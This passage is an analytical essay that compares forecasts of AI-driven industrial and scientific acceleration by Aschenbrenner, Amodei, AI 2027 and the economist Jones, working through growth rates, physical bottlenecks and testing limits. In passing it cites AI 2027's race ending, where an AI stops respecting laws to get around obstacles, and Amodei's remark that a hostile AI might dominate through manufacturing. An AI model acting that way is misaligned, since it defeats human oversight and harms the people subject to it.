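Nobody has a well-supported figure for the delay. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests choosing a physical technology, specifying how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and estimating how long they would need to develop the technology. Almost nobody is doing this, according to the article. Aschenbrenner's "few years" is a reasonable guess, but he doesn't derive it from a calculation like the ones he makes for chips and algorithms.

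### "30%/year and beyond"

Aschenbrenner thinks the economy could grow by "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Over ten years, an economy would become about 14 times as large at 30% a year and about a million times as large at two doublings a year. The upper end is faster than the robot economy in *AI 2027*, which doubles in about 7.6 months even with the help of trade. Judging by these figures, the two texts hardly disagree about how fast growth could become.

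*Situational Awareness* illustrates the industrial explosion with "self-replicating robot factories quickly covering all of the Nevada desert". The example has no date, but it helps show what the growth rates mean. On the rough estimate given earlier, the robot economy in *AI 2027* might occupy about 12,000 square kilometres at the end of 2028. Nevada covers about 286,000 square kilometres, or 24 times as much. Growing that much would take twelve years at 30% a year, or a little over two years at two doublings a year, and "quickly" suggests a rate closer to the second.

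*Situational Awareness* explains the economics in a footnote about "factorio-world", named after a video game in which players build ever-larger factories. A country today can keep adding factories and tools, but it has a fixed number of workers, so each addition helps less than the last. In a textbook model, output is proportional to *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Doubling capital while labour stays fixed raises output by only 26%. If robots do the work, however, factories can produce labour as well as capital, and doubling both doubles output. The extra output can go into more robots and factories, so growth no longer slows.

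Aschenbrenner says his growth rates follow "fairly straightforwardly" from economists' models. Faster growth does follow from these models, because removing the limit on labour removes the main reason for diminishing returns. But the growth rate depends on how long a set of robots and factories takes to produce another set, which economists have to supply as an assumption. The simple version of the model also leaves out land, ore and energy, any of which could replace labour as the scarce input.

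### What the history of growth can support

Aschenbrenner uses a table of "growth modes" to argue that such a jump has happened before. The first three columns below are his. The other two show how much faster each mode was than the one before, and what today's doubling time of 15 years would become after the same jump.

| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time of the world economy | Speed-up over previous mode | Next doubling time, if the speed-up repeats |
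|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years | | |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times | about 3 weeks |
| Science and commerce | 1730 | 58 years | 15 times | about 1 year |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | 3.9 times | about 4 years |
| Superintelligence? | 2030? | ??? | | |

The numbers come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), in which the economist Hanson fitted a sum of exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Hanson also makes the extrapolation shown in the last column. A doubling time of four years means growth of about 19% a year, so Aschenbrenner's 30% is near the cautious end of the growth rates the table suggests.

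However, the table's figures are less certain than they look. The May 2000 version of the paper gives the 58-year mode two question marks instead of a name. Hanson finds this mode hard to interpret and suspects it only smooths the transition from farming to industry. The mode disappears in the model he prefers, which lets the modes interact. That model fits the data about equally well, with an average error of 1.7% instead of 1.8%, but puts the next doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The same history therefore supports doubling times from just over a week to four years.

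The data are also sparse. Hanson had 54 data points, and only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. For most of history, the output figures are converted from population figures on the assumption that people lived close to subsistence. In the online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had built a statistical model of long-run growth said the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than a verbal debate.

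The sum of curves did well in one of Hanson's tests. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and output grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth. But industry was already growing by 1900, so the test shows that a model can project a growth mode that has already begun, which is much easier than forecasting one that nobody has yet seen.

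It is hard to dismiss faster growth just because it would be unprecedented, since farming and industry were once unprecedented too. But this history doesn't show whether AI will cause the next jump. Hanson also notes that fast-growing parts of an economy almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, and only very rarely raise everything else to their own growth rate. A robot sector could slow down in the same way, or it could speed up the rest of the economy.

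### Human barriers and natural ones

Aschenbrenner accepts that people could slow the industrial explosion. Regulation might require lawyers and doctors to be human long after AI is better at their jobs, and families may prefer human nannies. Society will also resist the pace of change and slow the expansion of robot factories. He expects these frictions to reduce overall GDP growth. But he thinks an industrial explosion will follow wherever people remove the barriers, and he suggests that competition may force them to remove barriers to military production.

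Some of these frictions matter more than others. A rule that protects doctors' jobs lowers average growth but doesn't stop anyone from building robots. Suppose protected jobs make up a quarter of the economy and grow by 2% a year while the rest grows by 30%. Total growth in the first year would still be 23%. Resistance to building factories is more serious because it slows the industrial explosion directly.

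The military exception would also take time to show up in the statistics. American military spending is roughly 3% of GDP, so if military production doubled in a year and everything else grew by 2%, the whole economy would grow by about 5%, far less than 30%. The doubling could still transform a war, and it would give rivals a strong reason to lift their own barriers.

Aschenbrenner expects power to be the biggest constraint on data centres, yet he calls the barriers to building them in the United States "entirely self-made". He blames climate commitments, permits, environmental reviews and utility regulation, which he says can stretch a few years' work into a decade or more. He thinks America has enough natural gas but lacks the permission and determination to build.

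*Situational Awareness* gives physical limits a much smaller role than human barriers in slowing industry. It mentions the slowness of physical tests and the time needed to build the first robots, and includes both in its few years of delay. A government can repeal a rule quickly, but a gearbox that must run for 10,000 hours to prove its durability needs nearly fourteen months. If most delays come from human barriers, growth depends on politics and could speed up suddenly in any country that decides to allow it. But if many are physical, even a government that removed every rule would have to wait.

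### A century of technology in less than a decade

Aschenbrenner expects the 2030s to bring as much technological progress as the whole twentieth century, which went from the first aeroplanes to the Moon landing and intercontinental missiles, in less than ten years. Amodei's better-known prediction of a century of progress in a few years is about biology and medicine, while Aschenbrenner's covers science and technology in general. Both imply a speed-up of around ten times.

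World output grew about 37-fold during the twentieth century, on Hanson's figures. Fitting that into ten years would require growth of about 43% a year, which is within the "30%/year and beyond" that Situational Awareness describes. Aschenbrenner's lower figure is thus roughly what would happen if construction kept pace with invention. But the twentieth century's growth also required a much larger population and many decades of building, which new ideas alone don't supply. Without robots to do the building, a decade could produce a century's worth of discoveries but far less than a century's worth of growth.

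In Aschenbrenner's account, robots also help produce discoveries. He told Patel that superintelligent research and the industrial explosion, with "robots making a lot of material", could together compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. More factories would provide more equipment for research, which would in turn improve the factories. Amodei's essay also describes compressed progress, but without robot factories.

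### Aschenbrenner's position in late 2026

Aschenbrenner has since brought forward the physical part of his forecast. He wrote to his hedge fund's investors on 24 November 2026, and *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he is betting on robots as well as Anthropic. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, by the Tencent journalist 晓静 (2026), describes two phases in the letter. In the first, already under way, AI speeds up the improvement of algorithms. In the second, from 2028, AI may help to design chips and build chip plants and data centres, with robots gradually taking over construction and maintenance.

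OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has a similar loop in mind. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman called self-replicating data centres "within grasp" in October and said OpenAI would direct its robotics programme at building them. So far, this plan is better evidence of what AI companies want than of what robots can do.

The first phase is roughly on schedule. Aschenbrenner now estimates that overall AI progress is 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before, the speed-up he forecast in 2024 for 2026–27. According to 晓静, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before by October 2026, and that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This is good evidence for the start of his sequence, but it doesn't test the later steps, in which robots have to work and factories have to multiply.

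Situational Awareness also shows how strongly physical limits apply even to AI research. Aschenbrenner admits that AI researchers can write 50 times as much code but may run only about twice as many experiments, because chips are scarce and some of the work needs human judgement. He thinks such limits will slow the acceleration without preventing it. But most industries depend on physical equipment at least as much as AI research does, so similar limits could hold them back too.

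His investments assume some of this scarcity will last. His fund expects that in 2029 computing power could sell for $26 per kilowatt-hour of electricity it uses, against a market expectation of $1.66. Prices that high would mean chip production was still far behind demand a year after superintelligence. Yet the letter also suggests that asteroid mining may become possible around 2030 and make gold less scarce. For both forecasts to come true, industry would have to go from a chip shortage to mining in space within about a year.

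## Machines of Loving Grace: a century of medicine in a decade

Amodei's argument centres on physical delays, which Aschenbrenner largely sets aside after allowing a few years for them. Both forecast progress at roughly ten times the normal speed, Amodei in medicine and Aschenbrenner in technology generally, but Amodei reaches his forecast by asking what a very intelligent AI would still have to wait for.

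### Planes, pilots and intelligence

Amodei thinks the effect of powerful AI will fall between two extremes and differ from field to field. He rejects the view that it would transform the world within seconds or days. He also rejects the view that it would add very little because a shortage of real-world data or resistance from society already limits progress, but he takes this view seriously and notes that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised it as a concern.

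To work out where, Amodei borrows the economic idea of marginal returns. An air force needs both planes and pilots. If it has 100 planes and 60 pilots, hiring another pilot puts another plane in the air, but once it has 100 pilots, the next one has nothing to fly, so the marginal return to pilots is zero. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way. Its marginal return is how much more gets done when intelligence increases and everything else stays fixed, which depends on the task and on how long people are willing to wait.

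The example treats the number of planes as fixed. A country with aircraft factories can build more, so a shortage lasts only until they are built. Believers in an industrial explosion would raise this objection, which Amodei doesn't discuss.

### Five limits

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do. He draws most of his examples from science, but all five apply to industry too.

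The speed of the outside world is probably the most important limit for factories. Cells grow and chemicals react at their own pace, and Amodei says hardware and materials science have similar delays. Builders usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, so an AI that designs a better mix must still wait four weeks for the standard test. If each test depends on the result of the last, ten tests take more than nine months, however fast the AI thinks.

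Another limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would do much better with the same results. Mining companies similarly have to drill to learn how much copper lies under a hill, although a cleverer geologist would drill in better places.

Some systems are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a huge improvement in computing or measurement lets us predict only a little further ahead. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about twenty days. So a power grid that runs on wind and sunlight would still need spare capacity, even if a superintelligence ran it.

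Amodei's examples of human constraints come from industry. Nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts all work, but he thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced their impact. He adds that an aligned AI, one that shares human values, wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get around such obstacles. This limit therefore depends on the AI's willingness to respect it, and the AI in the race ending of *AI 2027* eventually stops doing so.

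The last limit is physical law. Amodei mentions the speed of light and the number of transistors that fit on a chip. In heavy industry, energy is a better example. Smelting a tonne of aluminium by the standard process takes at least about 6 megawatt-hours, and real smelters use about 14. Perfect engineering could therefore cut electricity use by a little more than half, but more intelligence could not cut it further without a different process.

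Aschenbrenner's human-made barriers correspond to only one of these five limits.

Amodei expects intelligence to overcome most of these limits over time, though never physical laws. AI might develop cell cultures that replace experiments on live animals, or speed up the construction of a bigger particle accelerator. It might also help create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. *AI 2027* applies the same idea to factories with its special economic zones, which open within months. Amodei gives no such timing, and says only that "how fast it all happens and in what order" is the key question. His framework isn't enough to settle that question, because the answer depends on evidence about each field, and he works through that evidence in detail only for biology.

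### How ten years could contain a century of biology

Amodei calls his main forecast the "compressed 21st century". He expects biology and medicine to make as much progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives as human scientists would have made in 50 to 100 years.

Machines of Loving Grace bases its estimate on the claim that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. It counts roughly one major discovery a year and estimates that these account for more than half of all progress. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. The essay's guess is that many more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten times the current rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress.

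Amodei gives several reasons to expect the tenfold increase. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many discoveries could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often began as afterthoughts with little funding. Most discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

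These are good reasons to think that intelligence is scarce in biology, but they don't establish a tenfold speedup. The calculation also requires the rest of biology to speed up by the same factor. If major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is only 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years of progress instead of 100. Amodei avoids this problem by assuming that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries, and by having AI do almost all the work of biologists, including running experiments through lab robots or human assistants.

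New drugs would still need clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many patients. COVID vaccines won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. If a drug takes about a year from start to finish and needs a few attempts, it fits comfortably within his ten-year timeline.

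Amodei's predictions for that decade include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to 150 years. Some of his predictions go beyond a century of ordinary progress. For example, he notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 87% in a century, and the 95% reduction he considers possible would take almost 150 years. He also admits that even if scientists doubled lifespan within the decade, they might not know it yet, because people take decades to age.

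Two differences between medicine and industry suggest that AI would speed up industry less, although they don't show by how much. Amodei expects high returns to intelligence in biology partly because small, cheap projects have produced great discoveries, whereas a chip plant costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. He also notes that doctors and patients generally adopt new medicines once they exist, while other technologies that work well often run into social obstacles.

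### A thousand years in ten, but not a hundred in one

Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could bring 100 years of biological progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10 years, an idea he admits may sound absurd. This looks inconsistent, since 100 years of progress in one year and 1,000 years in ten years are both a hundredfold speed-up.

The difference is that more researchers can run more experiments in parallel but can't shorten the wait for each one. Suppose a treatment needs four year-long rounds of experiments, each depending on the one before. One team would need four years, and a thousand teams working on a thousand diseases would also need four years, but they would finish with a thousand treatments. Better experimental design might reduce four rounds to three, and Amodei expects some help of this kind, but he thinks a certain number of rounds is unavoidable because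 logic alone can't supply the results. Whether superintelligent designers would need so many rounds is an open question, and the answer is crucial to how quickly they could develop machines as well as medicines.

Running a thousand research programmes in parallel would take enough laboratories, animals and volunteers for all of them, and Amodei doesn't say where these would come from. A tenfold speed-up might need little extra equipment if the best projects are cheap, but a hundredfold speed-up would probably need a lot of new construction. His most ambitious scenario for biology therefore seems to depend on the industrial growth he leaves out.

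Factories are harder to build in parallel. Building a thousand at once takes a thousand factories' worth of machines and parts, which earlier factories have to make. Ten doublings would multiply an industry about a thousandfold, but they have to happen one after another. At six months each, they would take five years, and extra intelligence would speed this up only if it shortened the doublings.

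### The 20% dream

Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about inventions, partly because of human constraints. He also cites the complexity of economies and the corruption and weak institutions in poor countries, and he doubts that AI could or should plan a whole economy.

Amodei's one growth figure is 20% a year for developing countries, which he calls a "dream scenario" and "not what happens by default". Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, and he thinks AI advisers to finance ministries and central banks might match or beat that record. The other half would come from new technologies spreading through markets, as mobile phones did in Africa. These include energy technology, transport drones, building materials and medicine, which would make people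 more productive by getting rid of malaria and parasitic worms.

Amodei says this growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's current GDP per person in 5 to 10 years. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes only about $5,000 in five years, but about $12,400 in ten, close to China's roughly $13,000. If the 20% were growth in total GDP, income per person would reach only about $9,700 after ten years, because the region's population is growing by about 2.5% a year.

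He also says that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake the current American level of about $75,000 per head. To reach that level in ten years at 20% annual growth, a country would have to start at about $12,100. China could do it, but India, which starts at around $2,700, would reach less than $17,000.

In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview, Patel raised a more basic objection. Poor countries usually catch up by combining their underused workers with foreign capital and know-how. If AI makes labour plentiful everywhere, cheap workers no longer attract investment. Amodei replied that companies could build data centres in Africa and start AI-driven drug firms in developing countries. That would help, but data centres employ few people, and he didn't explain how whole economies would grow by 20% a year. He had partly anticipated the problem in 2024, when he warned that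 automation could make development harder for countries that hadn't yet industrialised.

### What Amodei leaves out

Amodei chose to set robotics, manufacturing and energy aside, so his silence about robot factories doesn't mean he expects none. Under his definition, powerful AI can control existing robots and could, in theory, design new ones for itself.

*Machines of Loving Grace* rules out a world transformed in seconds or days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. Neither *Situational Awareness* nor *AI 2027* predicts a change that fast. A robot economy that doubles every year would be consistent with the limits in Amodei's essay, unless building and testing a new generation of machines takes more than a year.

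In a footnote, Amodei writes that powerful AI will probably help to create even more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people might imagine. He argues that as AI gets smarter, other factors increasingly limit what it can achieve, and that those factors will set the speed of science. This differs from AI 2027 and Situational Awareness, in which the same feedback loop leads to superintelligence and then to the industrial boom.

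In another footnote, he imagines readers who find his vision "pretty tame" and tells them to get out more. He adds that tameness is good for society, and that his pace is probably near the limit of what people can absorb without extreme turbulence. This mixes a forecast with a preference, since change might still come faster than society can comfortably absorb, particularly if governments are competing for military power.

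The closing section on work comes closest to describing an automated economy. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, Amodei expects people to do well from the remaining 10%, because each hour of their work produces much more. He thinks people will keep an advantage in the physical world for "a significant time". In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that the current economic system stops making sense. He suggests a universal basic income, or a capitalist economy of AI systems that passes resources on to people, and says the economic pie would be "gigantic". He gives no date or size for this economy, but it would presumably have automated factories.

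### Amodei's position in 2026

Amodei returned to these subjects in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay mostly about the risks of AI, and in the interview with Patel a few weeks later. His claims about the economy were broader than in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

| Subject | *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | Essay and Patel interview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 20% a year in developing countries, as a dream scenario | 10–20% a year, with no restriction to developing countries |
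| A century of progress in a decade | Biology and medicine | "Scientific and economic progress" |
| Robots | No forecast | A revolution perhaps a year or two after powerful AI |
| Physical work | People keep an advantage for "a significant time" | Moving to physical jobs may not buy people much time |

Amodei says he had already suggested the 10–20% range in *Machines of Loving Grace*. That essay gave 20% as a dream for poor countries and 10% as either the East Asian record or half of that dream, and it gave no growth figure for rich countries. Extending the range to rich countries is a considerably stronger claim, because they already use the best available technology and can't grow quickly by copying others.

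The new range roughly fits his broader slogan. Income per head in rich countries normally grows by about 2% a year. Ten years of that growth in a single year would be about 22%, just above the top of his range.

He was firmer about the upper limit. He told Patel that computing power for AI was roughly tripling every year, but that the economy as a whole would not grow by 300% a year. Taken literally, 300% growth is two doublings a year, which is within the "multiple doublings a year" that Aschenbrenner considers possible. If Amodei meant that the economy wouldn't triple, he was ruling out 200% growth, which is a doubling every 7.6 months and matches the speed-up in *AI 2027*. On either reading, he rejects the fastest growth in the other texts. But he was talking about the whole economy, so a small robot sector could still double every few months without contradicting him. He didn't explain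 why the limit should be 20% rather than, say, 50%.

Doubts about robots don't seem to be the reason. Asked whether powerful AI would quickly solve robotics, Amodei said it would revolutionise the design and control of robots, and suggested adding "another year or two". That is at least as fast as Aschenbrenner's estimate of a few years. Amodei also thinks AI could take control of existing robots, build a fleet of them, or pay people to do physical work. He names manufacturing as one way a hostile AI might dominate the world.

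Amodei's main reason for expecting slower growth is that companies and governments take time to adopt a technology after it exists. He calls this diffusion "extremely fast, but not infinitely fast". Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to roughly $10 billion in 2025, yet large companies still took months longer than start-ups to adopt its coding tool because lawyers had to approve it, security teams had to check it, and managers had to explain the cost. Amodei thought powerful AI might exist within one to three years, but that trillions of dollars in revenue could take another year or two to follow, and conceivably five.

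Medicine has longer delays of the same kind. Getting COVID vaccines to the public took about a year and a half, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after scientists invented a vaccine. Amodei also worries that AI will discover drugs faster than regulators can process them, and wants simpler approval for drugs with large and obvious benefits.

Diffusion is a good reason to expect hospitals and food distributors to change slowly, but it gives less reason to expect slow growth in new robot factories, which can be built without an old company changing its habits. Patel made a similar point, suggesting that if established firms didn't want the AI geniuses, the geniuses could start their own. Amodei expects start-ups to replace some of the companies that adopt AI too slowly. New factories would still need land, power and parts, but slow procurement departments have little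 effect on the supply of these.

He worries that growth will be uneven for the same reason. Silicon Valley and places connected to it might grow by 50% a year while growth elsewhere hardly speeds up. Chiang's *Read With Me*, a set of notes on a World Economic Forum session, records a similar fear that roughly 10 million people could form a separate economy. If those people produced 1% of world output, 50% growth in their economy would add only half a percentage point to world growth in the first year.

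Amodei's most concrete industrial forecast concerns data centres. He told Patel that the industry would build an estimated 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and, if that amount tripled every year, might build about 300 gigawatts in 2029. That is more than half the average output of all American power stations. He did the sums in his head by extending a trend, and did not base the figure on a study of whether anyone could supply the turbines and transformers. But if he thinks such a build-up is possible, he must believe that physical industry can sometimes move quickly.

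Amodei's basic framework hasn't changed. A summary of another interview, Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*, still lists real-world constraints on the marginal productivity of intelligence among his main points. But he has become more worried about speed. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reported that he called this growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", referring to AI development rather than factories.

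### Does he expect more than he describes?

Some readers suspect that *Machines of Loving Grace* is milder than what Amodei really expects. He gives them some grounds by saying he wants to avoid the "sci-fi" tone of people who discuss uploaded minds and space exploration, because it makes audiences take the ideas less seriously. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Amodei's 2026 essay, accusing him of dismissing people who speak too plainly or say things that seem too weird.

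The 2024 essay also says little about AI that keeps improving and multiplying after it passes the threshold for powerful AI. It begins with millions of copies. If computing power tripled every year, one million copies could become 243 million in five years, even without better algorithms or more efficient chips. In his footnote about other limiting factors, Amodei explains why a smarter AI might not achieve much more, but he doesn't discuss what far more AIs could do if they also controlled far more robots and laboratories.

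But he probably doesn't privately expect an industrial explosion on the scale of the one in *AI 2027*. In 2026 he was no longer avoiding alarming subjects and openly discussed extinction, totalitarianism and robot fleets, but he still put growth at 10–20%.

Amodei's spending also suggests that he is not certain of an immediate boom. Fortune (2026) reported that he was investing more cautiously than the largest AI companies because even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. He told Patel that if he bought computing power on the assumption that revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, and demand arrived just a year late, the company would go bankrupt.

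## How much trial and error superintelligent designers would still need

Amodei thinks people or AIs must repeat experiments and hardware designs an "irreducible" number of times, and his forecast for medicine depends on this claim. *AI 2027* gives thinking a much larger role. In the race ending, the AI collective does about a century of thinking in six months. In the slowdown ending, the AIs design robots with "substantially less" real-world testing than human experts would need.

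The AI Futures Project accepts that AI would still need some tests to design robots, and Amodei expects AI to learn more from each experiment. They disagree about how many rounds of testing would be needed, but neither gives a number.

### Ten prototypes or three

Suppose a new robot arm needs ten successive prototypes, and each takes six weeks to build and test, for a total of 60 weeks. If the engineers spend one day of each round thinking and the rest waiting for parts and test results, an AI that thinks 100 times faster saves only about ten days. An AI that needs three prototypes instead of ten finishes in 18 weeks. Faster thinking therefore helps little here unless it reduces the number of prototypes.

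It might do that, because the AIs in the race ending could do about 23 years of thinking during one six-week test. They could study every measurement from the last prototype and everything anyone has written about robot arms. But only four consecutive tests fit in six months, so the AIs would get just four new results during a century of thinking about the arm.

The slowdown ending leaves even less time. The AIs are designing the new robots in February 2028. By May they have made "decades of design progress", and the robots match human dexterity in most kinds of movement. Three months is enough for two prototypes at six weeks each. The AIs could test small parts separately much faster, but nobody can show in three months that a robot will survive a year of factory work.

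More equipment can also reduce the number of rounds. Suppose engineers are looking for the best thickness for a part, and each prototype shows whether the part should be thicker or thinner. With one prototype per round, they halve the range each time, so ten rounds narrow it to about a thousandth. With ten evenly spaced prototypes per round, they divide the range by eleven each time, so three rounds narrow it slightly further. They build 30 prototypes instead of ten but finish in 18 weeks, without needing to be any smarter. This works when the engineers know what to measure, but it is much less useful against a failure that nobody thought to look for, such as a seal that starts leaking after two months.

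AI 2027 relies on better choices of experiment to speed up AI research. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its best AI at about 50 times human speed, roughly the labour of 15 million researchers. Algorithms improve only 50 times as fast as they would without AI, because the copies share a limited supply of chips for experiments. By February 2028 in the slowdown ending, 400,000 copies run at 75 times human speed. This doubles the labour, but progress is four times faster than in September, at 200 times the rate without AI. According to a footnote, speed-ups above about 25 times require an AI far better than the best researchers at deciding which experiments to run and what to learn from them.

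Skill at software experiments may not carry over fully to physical machines. A researcher can rerun a failed software experiment with one setting changed and record everything that happened inside the program. A broken gearbox leaves much less evidence, and its replacement won't be quite identical.

The transfer is harder because AI 2027 reaches superintelligence before AI has changed much of the physical economy. Astral Codex Ten describes its model as full superintelligences let loose on a normal human world. The superintelligences would therefore begin with laboratories and test data that people had built up at a human pace. AI Futures Project answers that the AIs have excellent simulations, as well as data from large fleets of robots that companies such as Tesla have already built.

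### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones turned Amodei's idea of marginal returns to intelligence into a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

The rate of progress is proportional to

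[∫ *r*(*j*)^θ d*j*]^(1/θ),

where *r*(*j*) is the output of task *j* and the integral runs over all the tasks. The number θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ were 1, the formula would give an ordinary average, and a huge improvement in one task would raise the total without limit. Jones assumes that θ is negative, so the slowest tasks matter most. At θ = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and one of them improves a millionfold, their harmonic mean rises only from 1 to just under 2.

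In his main examples, Jones sets θ at −1 and assumes that machines already do half the tasks and account for a third of spending. The table shows the largest speed-up that infinitely capable machines could achieve. The 50% row applies his formula to a case he doesn't work out.

| What the machines can do | Greatest speed-up in research |
|---|---|
| AI becomes infinitely good at half of the tasks that machines already do | 1.44 times |
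| Machines become infinitely good at all the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
| They also take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| They also take over 50% of human tasks | 9 times |
| They also take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

In this model, the range of tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them. A tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over about half of the tasks humans do. If machines take over 60%, a tenfold speed-up also requires them to be 100 times as productive as today's machines, but at 80% they need to be only about ten times as productive.

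Even these limits may be too high for a single project, because they assume that spending more on the remaining human tasks speeds them up. In the case where the speed-up is 2.25, infinitely good machines make research 1.5 times as fast, and moving the laboratory's machine budget to the human tasks adds another factor of 1.5. But a bigger budget can't make a six-week endurance test finish in four weeks. If all the remaining tasks were such waits, machines that took over 90% of human tasks would speed up a project 15 times instead of 225, and they would have to take over 85% for a tenfold speed-up. The laboratory could still spend the spare money on more projects, which is why Amodei finds a thousand years of progress in ten years easier to imagine than a hundred years in one.

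An earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor gives some support for his value of θ. It estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about −1. Jones also cites his own field, economics. His computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up by nearly as much.

However, the earlier study measured how people of different ability combine in a team, so it is indirect evidence about AI. The model also keeps the list of tasks fixed, so AI can do a task better or take it over from a person, but can't find a way of doing research that makes the task unnecessary. Amodei expects AI to find such ways over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with cell cultures. New tools can also add tasks, as the economist Bronwyn Hall notes in a comment on Jones's work. Particle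 physicists have far more computing power than before, yet people still do a large share of the important work.

Jones is more cautious than Amodei about medicine. He thinks superintelligence could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, but might speed up drug development only modestly because experiments make up so much of the work. If θ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, millions of AI geniuses would not produce a tenfold speed-up. Amodei would presumably reply that his AI biologists also direct laboratory work, through robots or human assistants. In Jones's terms, only the robots would remove human tasks, since an assistant following instructions is still doing one. Amodei's medical forecast may therefore depend on robots more than his essay suggests.

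Speeding up the whole economy would be harder still. Jones argues that slow industries hold back the economy just as slow tasks hold back a research project, so AI would have to speed up research in most industries to make overall productivity grow ten times as fast. He considers growth 1.2 or 1.5 times as fast much more feasible, and points out that even this would transform living standards over the long run.

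### Does intelligence have diminishing returns?

Jones allows machines to become infinitely good at a task. On his blog, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith collects arguments from people who doubt that there is so much room for improvement. The AI researcher François Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which changes very little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance limits how well anyone can predict events such as elections, and that trained people are already close to the limit.

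The investor Clifford Sosin argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts better but doesn't produce new facts. Engineers can calculate whether an ordinary steel beam will hold a given load because others have already measured the steel, but they can't calculate how a new alloy will wear against a new lubricant if nobody has measured anything similar. Reasoning can replace testing a prototype when existing facts determine the result, and an AI would have to work out how often they do. The long delay before anyone used CRISPR to edit genes suggests that people have missed a good deal of what known facts imply.

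Smith accepts that intelligence may have diminishing returns, but he thinks AI could still raise productivity enormously, partly because companies can copy an AI but not a person. Computers can also handle far more data than people, which might help with knowledge that nobody has written down. His example is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. Zeiss's workers each know different small tricks, and nobody knows them all. Smith suggests that a manufacturer could record its workers and machines in detail, have AI propose small improvements, and test them quickly. He asks readers to imagine companies improving any production process five times as fast as today.

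This is a good argument for faster industrial growth, but the growth would come from more trial and error. It also counts against the idea that a century of thought in a data centre would be enough. To learn Zeiss's tricks, the AIs would still have to spend time in its factory or repeat much of its experimentation.

Another of Smith's suggestions better supports *AI 2027*. He thinks nature may follow "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for a person to understand but regular enough for AI to use. Language seems to work this way, and he wonders whether turbulence or plasma does too. If wear and metal fatigue also follow such laws, an AI could predict many failures before anyone built a prototype. The protein-structure program AlphaFold is a partial precedent. It predicts shapes that biologists used to spend months or years working out, but it first had to be trained on many thousands of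 structures that they had measured in experiments.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get around Amodei's bottlenecks. Nobody could be, and "irreducible" is a strong word for a number he doesn't estimate. But his argument holds as long as some rounds of testing remain necessary. *AI 2027* is harder to believe because it depends on AIs finding ways around almost all the slow rounds within a few months.

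### Robots in simulation and in a car plant

The evidence that robot development could need less physical testing is strongest for training software to control a new robot body.

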